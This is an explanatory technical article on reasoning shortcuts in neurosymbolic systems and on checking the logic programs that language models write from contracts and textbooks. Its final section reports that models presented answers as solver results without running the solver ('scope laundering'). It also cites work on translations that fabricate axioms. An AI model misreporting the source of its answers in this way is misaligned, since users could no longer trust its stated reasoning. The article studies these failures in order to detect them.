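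Marconato and colleagues present this as a general theorem. It uses the number of symbol combinations that the rules exclude for each training output, averaged over the training data. If half of the driving images have the label `stop`, which excludes one combination, and half have the label `go`, which excludes three, the average is 2. The maximum is 3, one less than the number of combinations, and a task reaches it only if every output fits exactly one combination. Below the maximum, a sufficiently flexible network can have zero output loss and unlimited symbol loss. The symbol loss can be unlimited because it is logarithmic. The share of wrong symbols can't exceed 100 per cent, but it reaches that limit in the XOR example with flipped bits.

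### How hard it is to rule shortcuts out

An engineer can check all the maps for two symbols by hand. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) study how the difficulty grows. They treat the network's outputs as unknowns and the rules as constraints, and ask whether the intended labels are the only solution. In one example, four outputs stand for the digits 0 to 3, and the rules require the first and last to add up to 3 and the middle two to add up to 3. Even if each digit must appear exactly once, eight assignments satisfy the rules, and the seven unintended ones are shortcuts.

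Deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, given the intended labels and the requirement that each label appears once. A single shortcut shows that a task isn't free of them, and checking it is quick. But every known method for showing that a task has none requires an exponentially long search in the worst case. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which is at least as hard. Finding the smallest set of corrections from a given list that removes every shortcut is NP-hard.

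Takemura and colleagues show that a task can have shortcuts even when swapping the names of any two symbols breaks the rules, so testing such swaps cannot rule shortcuts out. For example, a program might encode only the order of a simple traffic light: green follows red, amber follows green and red follows amber. Swapping any two names breaks this order. But a network that outputs green for red, amber for green and red for amber satisfies every rule while getting every colour wrong.

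The worst case is not typical. For each of eight benchmark tasks, the solver clingo listed up to 10,000 shortcuts in about half a second or less. Two of the digit tasks had no shortcuts when each label could appear only once. Both driving tasks reached the limit, but the researchers represented the training data for these tasks with a handful of synthetic examples, so the full data might leave fewer shortcuts.

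Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, raises a more basic problem with the driving figures. The rules there depend on 20 separate yes-or-no symbols, and "each label appears once" has no natural meaning when those symbols share only two values. The count therefore depends on how the researchers converted the task, which their paper doesn't specify. Xu does not claim that the counts are wrong for that conversion. An engineer counting the shortcuts in a car's program should let each symbol keep its own set of values, as the 27 maps above do.

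### What trained networks learn

A network trained on a task that allows shortcuts may still learn the intended symbols, so experiments are needed to measure how often networks take shortcuts. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues trained networks to compute whether the number of 1s among three bits was odd. The training set contained every combination, and the networks received the true bits as input. The researchers kept 30 nearly optimal models for each of three methods (DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks). In all 90 models, the learned symbols scrambled the bits. When the task was digit addition and the training set contained every pair of digits, 83 to 100 per cent of the models took a shortcut, depending on the method.

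With separate detectors, none had taken a shortcut on either task. For the three bits, the theory predicts this if one shared detector handles all of them, because flipping all three changes whether the number of 1s is odd. Three independently trained detectors could still flip two of the bits without changing the answer.

Separate detectors did not ensure that networks identified digits correctly when the training data was incomplete. In another addition task, the networks were trained on only 16 of the 100 pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. Networks trained with the semantic loss got almost every sum right (an F1 score of 99.3 out of 100) but misidentified nearly every digit (0.2).

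The researchers also tested DeepProbLog on real dashcam images with 21 symbols, where it scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on symbols. The difficulty of recognizing symbols in such images could explain a low score without a shortcut, but the same system scored 60.5 on symbols when it also received symbol labels in training. Its action score fell to 68.2, so a developer who chose between the two versions by action score would have picked the one with the lower symbol score.

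These experiments used small networks, but there is little reason to expect larger ones to avoid the problem by themselves. In the theory, shortcuts remain even with unlimited data and a network that can learn any map.

Xu's more recent experiments suggest where to look for cases in which the output is right but the symbols are wrong. On arithmetic with handwritten digits, ten networks per task produced 94 such cases out of 40,000. All 94 were multiplications with the answer 0. If one digit is 0, the other has no effect on the product, so the label contains no information about the other digit. When Xu changed the arithmetic so that 7 behaved as 0 normally does, all of the cases were multiplications by 7.

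Ordinary recognition errors would have caused about 62 such cases, so training accounted for only part of the total. Twelve other outputs were ambiguous in theory, but no network made this kind of error on them. A developer who counts possible shortcuts therefore learns what the outputs fail to rule out, but not how likely each shortcut is.

### False traces, the ambulance and the wrong proof

The shortcut in the driving table produces the same trace, `stop :- red_light`, for a red light, a pedestrian, or both together. Every derivation in the car's records would be valid, but an investigator who searched the records for stops caused by pedestrians would find none and might conclude that the car had never encountered a pedestrian.

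Reusing the symbols can turn a false explanation into a dangerous action, as with the emergency vehicle that drives on when a person is in the road. Suppose it is an ambulance with this rule:

```
go :- emergency, not pedestrian.
```

The rule is correct and the program applies it correctly. But under the shortcut in the driving table, `pedestrian` is always false, so the ambulance drives at the pedestrian.

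Of the 26 shortcuts, 15 make the ambulance drive at a pedestrian in at least one kind of scene. Another eight never do this, but they make it wait at a red light with nobody in the road, because the network wrongly detects a pedestrian. The remaining three are wrong only about whether the light is red when a pedestrian is present, which doesn't affect this rule's result. All 26 produce the same braking in the original car, so the developer can't tell from braking tests which one the network has learned.

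Formal verification doesn't catch the error either. Its purpose is to prove that a system has a property for all inputs, and here the property is about named symbols. An engineer might ask for a proof that the ambulance never goes in an emergency while there is a pedestrian in the road. The formula would be:

$$\forall x:\ \text{emergency}(x) \land \text{pedestrian}(x) \rightarrow \neg\,\text{go}(x)$$

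If the rule above is the only one for `go`, the proof is immediate, because the rule requires `pedestrian` to be false. But $\text{pedestrian}(x)$ means that the network outputs `pedestrian` for image $x$, not that the image shows one. If the network never outputs `pedestrian`, the formula is true of every image, even when the ambulance drives at people. Marconato and colleagues note that the network that defines the symbols may come from a third party, in which case the engineer may know little about how it was trained.

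### What a shortcut leaves intact

A shortcut does not make the original car worse at braking. When training includes all four kinds of scene, each of the 26 shortcuts stops the car in exactly the scenes where the correct symbols would. Marconato and colleagues therefore say that shortcuts are not an issue when the only goal is accurate outputs that comply with the rules. Removing them may not be worth the effort for a developer who needs only a braking decision.

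A system's accuracy is reliable only while new scenes resemble the training scenes. The car whose pedestrian detector never fires was accurate as long as every pedestrian appeared with a red light, but it failed when a pedestrian appeared without one.

Compliance with the rules is more robust, because when the program computes the output, that output follows from the rules and symbols even if the scene is unfamiliar or the symbols are wrong. But compliance has the same limit as the proof about the ambulance. A car that complies with `stop :- pedestrian.` stops whenever its network outputs `pedestrian`, and the network may output it when no one is in the road or fail to output it when someone is.

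## Testing and correcting what the symbols mean

The most direct way to find out what `pedestrian` stands for is to have people label the symbols in some test images and compare their labels with the network's. A few hundred labels, far fewer than training would need, can reveal a symbol that is mostly wrong. Without human labels, an engineer can work out which shortcuts the task allows, or train several networks and see where their labels differ.

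### Checking symbols against labels

Suppose an engineer tests the car's network on 1,000 labelled images. A confusion matrix counts which symbols the network reports for each kind of scene:

| True scene | Neither | `red_light` only | `pedestrian` only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road (500) | 495 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Red light only (300) | 3 | 297 | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrian only (100) | 2 | 93 | 5 | 0 |
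| Both (100) | 0 | 96 | 0 | 4 |

The car takes the right action on 990 of the images, but the network reports a pedestrian in only 9 of the 200 images that contain one. On roads without a red light, the network reports 93 of 100 pedestrians as red lights (third row).

Each symbol's accuracy would hide much of this. `pedestrian` is right on 80.9 per cent of the images because 800 of them contain no pedestrian, and a network that never detected one would score 80 per cent. The engineer should look at recall, the share of actual pedestrians that the network detects, which is 4.5 per cent. Precision, the share of detections that are right, is 100 per cent, but the F1 score is only 0.09.

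Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, present rsbench, a set of test tasks and metrics for this purpose. One metric, concept collapse, measures how many of the available symbol values a network leaves unused. If the matrix has $m$ columns and $p$ of them contain at least one entry,

$$\text{collapse} = 1 - \frac{p}{m}$$

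On an addition task that included only some pairs of digits, DeepProbLog had an F1 score of 0.94 for the sums but 0.06 for the digits. Its collapse was 0.61, so it was using about four of the ten digits. But a low collapse is weak evidence that symbols are correct. A network that swaps pedestrians and red lights fills every column and has a collapse of 0. The network in the table also has a collapse of 0, because nine stray outputs are enough to fill the last two columns. In a task about patterns of coloured shapes, Logic Tensor Networks had a collapse of 0.00 but an F1 score of only 0.35 for the symbols.

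The test images should also include combinations missing from the training data. If every pedestrian in the test set stands near a red light, a `pedestrian` detector that responds to the light has perfect recall. The engineer should label pedestrians at green lights and on roads without lights, even if such images are rare.

Another test is to keep the symbols and change the rules. Bortolotti and colleagues generated artificial traffic scenes and switched to rules that let an ambulance cross red lights in an emergency. DeepProbLog's F1 score for actions fell from 0.80 to 0.62. The score of an ordinary network without rules fell further, from 0.93 to 0.47, so a drop alone doesn't show that the symbols are at fault.

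If the labels show that the symbols have only swapped meanings, the engineer can rename them. This wouldn't work for the network in the table, because its `red_light` symbol covers both red lights and most pedestrians, and renaming it wouldn't separate them.

### Counting the possible shortcuts with a tool

When a program has too many symbols to count shortcuts by hand, the rsbench tool countrss can be used. It encodes the requirement that every training output stay correct as a logical formula, and each solution to the formula assigns one possible set of meanings to the symbols. A solver then counts the solutions, exactly for small tasks and approximately for large ones.

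Bortolotti and colleagues demonstrate the tool on two three-bit programs, "and" and XOR. When the training data contains every combination of bits, the tool finds 6 assignments for "and" and 24 for XOR. For "and", these are the six possible orders of the three bits, including the intended one. XOR also allows flipping any two bits, which gives four variants of each order. With a single training example, the count for XOR rises to 192. The count for "and" rises to 48 if the example is positive and 336 if it is negative, because a positive example fixes the value of all three bits.

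The tool assumes that each learned symbol depends on only one true symbol, because the formula would otherwise be too large to solve. Under this assumption, the two stopping rules allow only the intended meanings and a straight swap. The tool misses the other 25 shortcuts, including the one in which `red_light` fires for both red lights and pedestrians. A low count is therefore reassuring only if the network has separate detectors.

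### Comparing several networks

An engineer can also train several networks until all of them brake correctly, then compare their symbols. If the task has no shortcuts, networks that fit it perfectly must agree. But agreement doesn't prove that the task has no shortcuts, because the networks may all have learned the same one.

*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) presents a method for making this disagreement more likely. It trains an ensemble of concept extractors with an extra loss term that, as Marconato and colleagues explain, encourages each one to learn a different shortcut. The system then averages their outputs. For $r$ extractors, the uncertainty about the symbols $c$ in image $x$ is the entropy of the average:

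$$H\Big(\frac{1}{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r} p_j(c \mid x)\Big)$$

Suppose five extractors are given a scene with a pedestrian on a road without traffic lights. Three output only `pedestrian` and two output only `red_light`. The averages are 0.6 and 0.4, and the entropy is 0.97 bits. On an empty road, none of the five outputs either symbol, and the entropy is 0. A user would know to distrust the reason for the first decision, even though all five extractors lead to the same decision, that the car should stop.

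A single network often can't represent this kind of uncertainty. If it assigned independent probabilities of 0.6 to `pedestrian` and 0.4 to `red_light`, the probability of `stop` would fall to 1 − (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.76, which training would penalize. According to Marconato and colleagues, ensembles of 5 to 10 extractors work well in practice. A newer method, NeSyDM, uses one diffusion model that fills in the symbols step by step, and its uncertainty estimates are at least as good.

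Both methods help decide which symbols people should label, though neither corrects a symbol. In experiments with BEARS, asking people about the most uncertain symbols worked better than choosing them by a single network's confidence, which tends to be high even for wrong symbols.

### Naming symbols after training

The symbols in a NeSyFOLD program begin as filter numbers, such as `f54`, and get their names only after training. Padalkar and colleagues automate the naming with images in which people have marked every pixel as part of a bed, a door or some other object. For each filter, the algorithm takes the ten images with the strongest response and keeps only the area to which the filter responded. It then scores each object:

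$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{pixels of the object inside the area}}{\text{pixels in the area}}$$

The algorithm adds up the scores over the ten images and rescales them. The filter's name includes the top-scoring object and any other object whose score is within a chosen margin of the top score. If a filter scores 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for doors and 0.1 for drawers, a margin of 0.1 gives the name `cabinets1_door1`. The numbers in the name distinguish the filter from others for the same objects.

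To check the names, the researchers looked at test images that the program had classified correctly. For each filter that helped satisfy a rule by being on, they judged whether the image area it responded to showed an object in its name. One matching object was enough, so names that listed more objects passed more often. The check also left out filters that were off. A rule with the condition `not bed` needs the `bed` filter to come on whenever there is a bed, and looking only at images where it came on can't show whether it missed beds in others.

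de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021), in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, start from the names instead. They take concepts from an ontology, a formal description of a field's concepts and how they relate, and train a small *mapping network* to read each concept from the main network's internal activity. The main network stays unchanged.

They tested this on three networks that recognized types of train in drawings with about 99 per cent accuracy. Each mapping network learned from 800 labelled images, with another 200 used to choose its design. The 12 mapping networks, four for each main network, used a selected part of the main network's activity and reached accuracies between 93 and 99 per cent. They then used the ontology's rules to derive reasons for each classification, for example that a train was of type B because it was long and carried freight.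 Depending on the main network, all the reasons were correct for 85.5 to 94.2 per cent of the images.

The researchers also covered parts of each drawing with a grey square to see which parts affected the mapping networks. The networks' responses made sense to them in 94 per cent of the images. For instance, the network for passenger wagons changed its answer when the wagon that had a circle was hidden.

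A mapping network can detect a concept that the main network doesn't need for its task. One of the three main networks identified a type of train whose definition didn't depend on length, but a mapping network could still detect long trains because most examples of that type were long. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite therefore describe their justifications as plausible accounts of how a network might have reached its output. To test whether the network did reach its output that way, an engineer would have to swap the activity for `long_train` between images, as in the tests of extracted programs.

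### When a name fits the strongest responses and fails elsewhere

Suppose a filter is on in 500 of 10,000 images. Wheelchairs appear in 10 of the 10,000, and the filter is on in 9 of those. If these 9 images produce its strongest responses, a person who looks at the top ten will see nine with wheelchairs and name the filter `wheelchair`. But the other 491 images where the filter is on contain no wheelchair, so a trace that cites `wheelchair` whenever the filter is on would be wrong 98 per cent of the time.

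These proportions come from a simulation in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025). The name has 90 per cent recall and 95 per cent accuracy, but only 1.8 per cent precision. The paper's medical example is a neuron in a chest X-ray model that seems to detect lung opacity but actually responds to a hospital's markings on the image. The name "lung opacity" could pass every test on that hospital's images and still fail on images from another hospital.

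Yan and colleagues also prove how far the choice of a name can be trusted. Suppose an algorithm compares a neuron with every name in a list $C$ on $n$ randomly chosen images, and picks the name $\hat{c}$ with the highest accuracy. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{accuracy}(\hat{c}) \;\ge\; \max_{c \in C}\, \text{accuracy}(c) \;-\; 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 names, 10,000 images and 95 per cent confidence, the chosen name is within about 4.6 percentage points of the best one on the list. For recall, only the images that contain the object count towards $n$. If only ten images contain a wheelchair, the margin is larger than 100 points, so the guarantee is uninformative.

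The theorem compares the chosen name only with the others on the list, so even the best name may be poor. It also covers only new images from the same source, so it wouldn't help with the X-ray model in another hospital.

Some neurons' names change with the images used to name them. The naming method CLIP-Dissect called one neuron "merchandising", "slogan" or "signage", depending on the number of images. Yan and colleagues suggest naming each neuron again on 100 random resamples of the images and reporting all the names needed to cover 95 of the 100 runs. In one image classifier, a neuron's most frequent name came up in 67 per cent of runs on average with CLIP-Dissect and 79 per cent with an older method, NetDissect.

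They also derive a probability that the reported set contains the right name, assuming that name is on the list and clearly better than the others. The proof treats the runs as independent, but they all reuse the same images. If those images all come from one hospital, the same error can appear in every run.

### Information hidden in soft values

A symbol's value is often a probability, which can carry more information than a yes or no. *Leakage* occurs when the exact value carries information that the symbol's name doesn't cover.

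Suppose the car should also stop for cyclists, but the program has no symbol for them. For an image with a cyclist, the training label is `stop`, while the symbol labels mark `pedestrian` and `red_light` as false. Training may then set both symbols to 0.4. Neither counts as true, but the probability of `stop` is 1 − (0.6 × 0.6) = 0.64, so the car stops. A trace that lists only symbols above 0.5 would show no reason for the stop.

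To test for leakage, an engineer can compute every output twice, first with the soft values and then with each value rounded to 0 or 1, and count how often the two agree. For the cyclist, rounding changes `stop` to `go`. A disagreement isn't always leakage, since 0.4 might be a reasonable value for both symbols when an image shows a blurred figure beside a dim light. The engineer should look at the images on which the outputs differ. If many of them show cyclists, the program needs a symbol for cyclists. Rounding the values in the finished car would remove the leak, but the car would no longer stop for cyclists.

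A more sensitive test is to take images with the same rounded symbols and train a small classifier to find the cyclists from the soft values alone. If it does better than chance on new images, the values contain information about cyclists, whether or not the program's output depends on that information. Neither test detects a shortcut with definite values. For example, a network that gives `red_light` a value of 1 for every pedestrian passes the rounding test because rounding leaves that value unchanged.

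### What each repair leaves unresolved

Once a test has found a wrong symbol, the engineer can change the training labels, the rules, the network or the training objective. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, worked out how far two of these repairs reduce the number of maps that fit the training data. Let $|S_y|$ be the number of symbol combinations that lead to output $y$, and let $\nu_y$ be the number of these for which the network also gets symbol labels. The number of fitting maps, including the intended one, is

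$$\prod_y |S_y|^{\,|S_y| - \nu_y}$$

If the network must also be able to reconstruct each scene from its symbols, no two scenes can share a combination, and the number falls to

$$\prod_y \big(|S_y| - \nu_y\big)!$$

When all four kinds of scene occur in training, 27 maps initially fit the driving program. The table shows the results of applying these formulas and the same kind of count to the other repairs.

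| Repair | Maps left | Main cost | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label the symbols in pedestrian-only scenes | 9 | People's time | The other two stopping scenes stay ambiguous |
| Label the symbols in all three stopping scenes | 1 | More of people's time | The number of combinations doubles with each new symbol |
| Train on the ambulance rule as well | 4 | Emergency images with correct actions | `red_light` can be wrong when a pedestrian is present |
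| Use separate detectors | 1 | Isolating each object in the image | Shortcuts return if a kind of scene is missing |
| Add reconstruction | 6 | A second network to rebuild the image | The network can still swap symbols |
| Add contrastive learning | No guarantee | Choosing suitable changes to images | The network can still swap symbols |
| Use prototypes | 1, if the symbols form separate clusters | A few labelled examples per symbol | Clusters may overlap |

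### Labels, rules and tasks

Labelling the symbols is the most reliable repair, but labelling only some scenes can leave dangerous errors uncorrected. If people label the scenes with only a red light and those with only a pedestrian, three maps are still possible, and they differ on scenes that contain both. Under one of them, the network reports only the red light in those scenes, so an ambulance that used its symbols, and was allowed to run red lights, would drive at the pedestrian.

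Bortolotti and colleagues used a few labels to train a concept bottleneck model, which predicts named symbols and combines them with a learned linear formula. On the addition task, with 100 labelled examples covering four of the ten digits, it achieved an F1 score of 0.44 for digits, compared with 0.06 for DeepProbLog without labels. On the artificial traffic scenes, with about 700 labelled examples, it did better on symbols (0.61 against 0.49) but worse on actions (0.60 against 0.80), probably because a linear formula can't express the traffic rules. Developers can also have a large vision model produce the labels, but people should check a sample because Marconato and colleagues warn that these models sometimes get basic concepts wrong.

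Adding a rule takes less work when a suitable one exists. The constraint `:- red_light, green_light.` prevents the network from labeling a pedestrian at a green light as a red light. But this works only if the network predicts `green_light` correctly. The two stopping rules don't ensure this, so a network could satisfy the constraint by never predicting `green_light`.

A second task can rule out wrong meanings, as labels do. Training on the ambulance rule, with the correct action for every kind of scene in an emergency, leaves only maps in which `pedestrian` is right. But it is easy to misjudge which task will work. Marconato and colleagues return to the example with two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Also asking which digit is larger still allows 3 and 6 for the first pair and 4 and 1 for the second. They recommend asking for the product instead and write that only the intended digits then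 fit, but exchanging 4 with 5, or 3 with 2, changes neither the sum nor the product. Asking for the sum, the product and which digit is larger rules out these exchanges too.

### Changing the network or its training

Separate detectors are harder to use on a real dashcam image than in the two-symbol example, because something first has to find the pedestrians and traffic lights. Developers can use object-detection software for this, but its errors become errors in the symbols.

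Reconstruction prevents a network from using the same symbols for pedestrians and red lights, because it couldn't rebuild both from them, but the network can still swap the two. Marconato, Teso and Passerini tested reconstruction on the XOR of three bits, where it reduces the number of maps that fit from 65,536 to 576. DeepProbLog learned a shortcut both with and without it. Rebuilding a street scene is much harder than rebuilding three bits, and a network may need the outline of each object to do it.

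Contrastive learning has a similar effect and is easier to train. It trains the network to give the same symbols to two altered versions of one image, and different symbols to different images. The alterations must preserve the image's meaning. Turning a 6 upside down, for example, would teach the network that 6 and 9 are the same digit.

With prototypes, people label a few examples of each symbol value, and the network averages its internal representations of them. It then classifies a new image by its distance from each average. If $z(x)$ is the network's representation of the image and $\mu_c$ is the average for value $c$, a typical formula is

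$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{-d(z(x),\, \mu_c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{-d(z(x),\, \mu_{c'})}}$$

where $d$ is the distance. Marconato and colleagues report a proof that this removes as many shortcuts as full symbol labels, provided that each value forms its own cluster. Handwritten digits are likely to meet that condition. Pedestrians in photographs, who may be close, distant or half hidden, are less likely to.

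Repairs can also conflict. Smoothing keeps a network from giving any symbol a probability near 0 or 1, while training with labels or reconstruction pushes the probabilities toward those extremes.

### A repair through the logic itself

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, by Takemura and Inoue, changes how the rules train the network. Their method writes the program as a matrix in which each column stands for a statement or its negation, so a broken rule produces a correction for the statement responsible. The method also turns each constraint into a rule for an extra statement that must stay false.

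In one experiment, the researchers removed every label for the digit 6 and gave the networks the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when upside down. A network can satisfy this rule by never classifying an upside-down image as a 9. Networks trained with the semantic loss did this for every test image of a 6 and recognized none of them. DeepProbLog also recognized none. The matrix method recognized 92.3 per cent, and DeepStochLog, a system based on probabilistic grammars, recognized 97.7 per cent. On a second set of handwritten digits, the matrix method fell to 42.4 per cent and DeepStochLog to 56.6 per cent.

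The other experiment used the digits 0 to 4 and only four sums: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. These sums determine the values of 0 and 1 but leave three possible assignments for the other digits. The matrix method identified 41.1 per cent of the digits correctly, which is about the share of 0s and 1s in the test images, so it had learned one of the wrong assignments. With three more sums, 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4, it reached 99.5 per cent. NeurASP, which trains networks through an answer set solver, improved from 41.1 to 99.3 per cent with the same additions.

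DeepProbLog stayed at 0.2 per cent throughout, which points to a failure in training or in the experimental set-up. Any network that fits the four original sums must recognize 0 and 1, so it would score at least 40 per cent. The researchers treat the result as a failure to escape a shortcut, but it is little evidence about how DeepProbLog handles shortcuts.

The sum 0 + 2 rules out both wrong assignments because it fixes the value of 2, and the original sums then fix 3 and 4. With that sum added, NeurASP scored 97.4 per cent, but the matrix method scored only 68.3. The matrix method's remaining errors came from training, since the task no longer had any shortcuts. Even after removing every shortcut from a task, a developer still has to test the trained network's symbols against labels.

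## Checking programs that language models write from text

When a language model writes a program from a contract or a regulation, both the symbols and the rules come from the text, so a reader can compare the program with its source. In most such systems, the language model translates the text and a question into logic, a solver computes the answer, and the language model or a fixed template turns that answer into prose. The design goes back to two methods from 2023. *Logic-LM* (2023) passes the formulas to a deterministic solver, such as a logic programming engine. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) explains that the other method, Faithful Chain-of-Thought, translates the question into Python, Datalog (a relative of Prolog) or PDDL (a language for planning problems).

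*Logic-LM* calls its reasoning faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". The solver guarantees that the answer follows from the formulas, but not that the formulas match the text, which it never receives.

### One clause, two translations

*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with real non-disclosure agreements. One clause lets the recipient use confidential information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". Does it follow that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement?

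To put this into logic, let $\text{used}(i,p)$ mean that the recipient uses item $i$ for purpose $p$, $\text{disclosed}(i,p)$ that the other party disclosed the item for that purpose, and $\text{stated}(p)$ that the agreement states the purpose. For a recipient who keeps to the contract, the clause $P$ and the proposed conclusion $H$ are:

$$P:\ \forall i,p\ \big[\text{used}(i,p) \rightarrow \text{disclosed}(i,p)\big]$$

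$$H:\ \forall i,p\ \big[\text{used}(i,p) \rightarrow \text{stated}(p)\big]$$

Wang and colleagues use a strict definition of "follows". $P$ entails $H$ if $P$ can't be true while $H$ is false, and it contradicts $H$ if the two can't both be true. Z3, a solver that decides whether a set of formulas can all be true together, tests both possibilities:

| Can $P$ be true and $H$ false? | Can $P$ and $H$ both be true? | Answer |
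|---|---|---|
| no | yes | entailment |
| yes | no | contradiction |
| yes | yes | neutral |
| no | no | $P$ contradicts itself |

The clause is neutral. Suppose the other party emails a customer list so that the recipient can evaluate a merger, and the agreement mentions only product testing. A recipient who uses the list to evaluate the merger obeys $P$ and breaks $H$, while a recipient who uses nothing satisfies both. (Z3 leaves facts that nobody has stated open, whereas Prolog would treat them as false.)

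Now suppose the language model takes "the purpose for which it was disclosed" to mean a purpose stated in the agreement, and writes:

$$P':\ \forall i,p\ \big[\text{used}(i,p) \rightarrow \text{stated}(p)\big]$$

This is the same formula as $H$, so the solver returns "entailment" and every step of the trace is valid. The mistake is natural because many agreements do state why the parties are sharing information. A useful set of checks must distinguish $P$ from $P'$.

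### The ways a translation goes wrong

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) sorts translation errors into four groups. In the table below, an axiom is a formula that the solver accepts without proof.

| Group | Error | Correct formula | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | Reversed direction | $P \rightarrow Q$ | $Q \rightarrow P$ |
| | Wrong connective | $P \rightarrow Q$ | $P \land Q$ |
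| | Wrong negation | $\neg P$ | $P$ |
| | Wrong quantifier | $\forall x\, P(x)$ | $\exists x\, P(x)$ |
| | Wrong scope | $\forall x\,(P(x) \rightarrow Q)$ | $(\forall x\, P(x)) \rightarrow Q$ |
| | Swapped arguments | $R(a,b)$ | $R(b,a)$ |
| | Wrong predicate | $\text{Likes}(a,b)$ | $\text{Loves}(a,b)$ |
| Fabrication | Unstated axiom | none | $P$ |
| | Conclusion as axiom | $Q$, still to be proved | $Q$, as an axiom |
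| Omission | Missing premise | $P$ | none |
| | Dropped condition | $\forall x\,(P(x) \rightarrow Q(x))$ | $\forall x\, Q(x)$ |
| Contradiction | Conflicting axioms | $P$ | $P$ and $\neg P$ |

Small changes to the contract clause have large effects. Reversing the implication obliges the recipient to use every item for every purpose for which the other party disclosed it. If the condition $\text{used}(i,p)$ is dropped, the formula means that the other party disclosed every item for every purpose, so the clause no longer forbids anything. The faulty $P'$ uses the predicate `stated` instead of `disclosed`.

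A program with any of these errors can still run. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in mathematics. Language models translated 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A translation compiled if Lean accepted it as well formed. It counted as faithful if it also scored at least 9 out of 10 with each of two language models acting as judges. An agent built on GPT-5.2 could use search and Lean's error messages. Of its translations, 87.2 per cent compiled, but only 57.7 per cent both compiled and counted as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed that translation errors accounted for 23.8 of the 29.5 percentage points between these figures.

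In one of these errors, the original, true statement was that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The agent's Lean version looked the same but was false. The inverse symbol differs from its ordinary meaning in Lean's mathematical library, which defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition but lacks the identity.

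Repairing programs until they compile increases the number that compile but don't faithfully represent the text. In experiments that gave an agent different sets of tools, providing Lean's error messages raised the share of statements that compiled by an average of 49.3 percentage points, but 22.1 of those points came from statements that failed a faithfulness test.

Newer models do much better. With one attempt and no tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced statements that compiled in 94.3 and 96.0 per cent of cases. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, rejected 54 of them. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the rejections and attributed only 4 to translation errors. They attributed most of the other 50 to mistakes by the judge and some to defects in the textbook statements. The review had missed about one error in six when Zhang and colleagues compared it with human labels, and Claude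 Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work, but neither problem is likely to account for most of the 50.

The pattern has a simple explanation. Let $e$ be the share of a translator's compiling statements that are wrong, $m$ the share of wrong statements that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of correct statements that it rejects. The share of rejections that are real errors is

$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m) + (1-e)f}$$

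Suppose a judge accepts 10 per cent of wrong formulas and rejects 10 per cent of correct ones ($m = f = 0.1$). Then 79 per cent of its rejections are real errors when the translator gets 30 per cent of statements wrong, but only 8 per cent are when the translator gets 1 per cent wrong. An engineer with a strong translator should therefore check a rejected formula before concluding that it is wrong.

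The results for mathematics may be better than an engineer can expect for contracts. The textbooks are public, so the newer models may have seen them in training. Lean's library also supplies most of the symbols, whereas a model translating a contract usually has to invent its own.

### Run the solver outside the model

An engineer should first check that the answer the user receives comes from the solver. Wang and colleagues tested five language models on questions about contracts, with labels based on the strict definition of entailment. Each model answered directly from the text and also wrote formulas. The researchers then obtained two answers from the formulas, one from the model itself and one by running the Z3 solver.

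| Model | Accuracy from the text | Accuracy when the model reads its formulas | Accuracy when Z3 runs them | Unusable programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 74.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 45.3 | 23.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 69.1 | 48.3 | 15.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 58.6 | 42.1 | 28.7 |

A program was unusable if it still failed to run after three rounds of repair, or if its premises contradicted each other. Unusable programs counted as wrong answers, which partly explains why the solver was less accurate than the models themselves. Without them, the solver's accuracy would be about 64 per cent on GPT-OSS's programs, close to the model's own 65.3 per cent, and about 59 per cent on DeepSeek's. But Claude's programs all ran, and the solver was still 8.5 percentage points less accurate than Claude.

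The solver is still worth including because its answer is, by definition, the one that the formulas support. When the model was right and the solver wrong, the formulas were incomplete or wrong, and the model made up for this by reasoning informally. A reader given the correct answer with those formulas would have a false explanation of it, like a passenger given rules that the car's network doesn't use when it brakes.

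The models also presented such answers as the solver's results, although the prompt asked them to run the solver and they had not. Wang and colleagues call this *scope laundering* when the reported answer differs from what Z3 returns for the same formulas. The rate ranged from 15.3 per cent for GPT-OSS to 52.5 per cent for Qwen. Excluding Qwen's unusable programs lowers its rate to 28.6 per cent. In most of the cases they describe, the model reported entailment or contradiction where the solver found neither.

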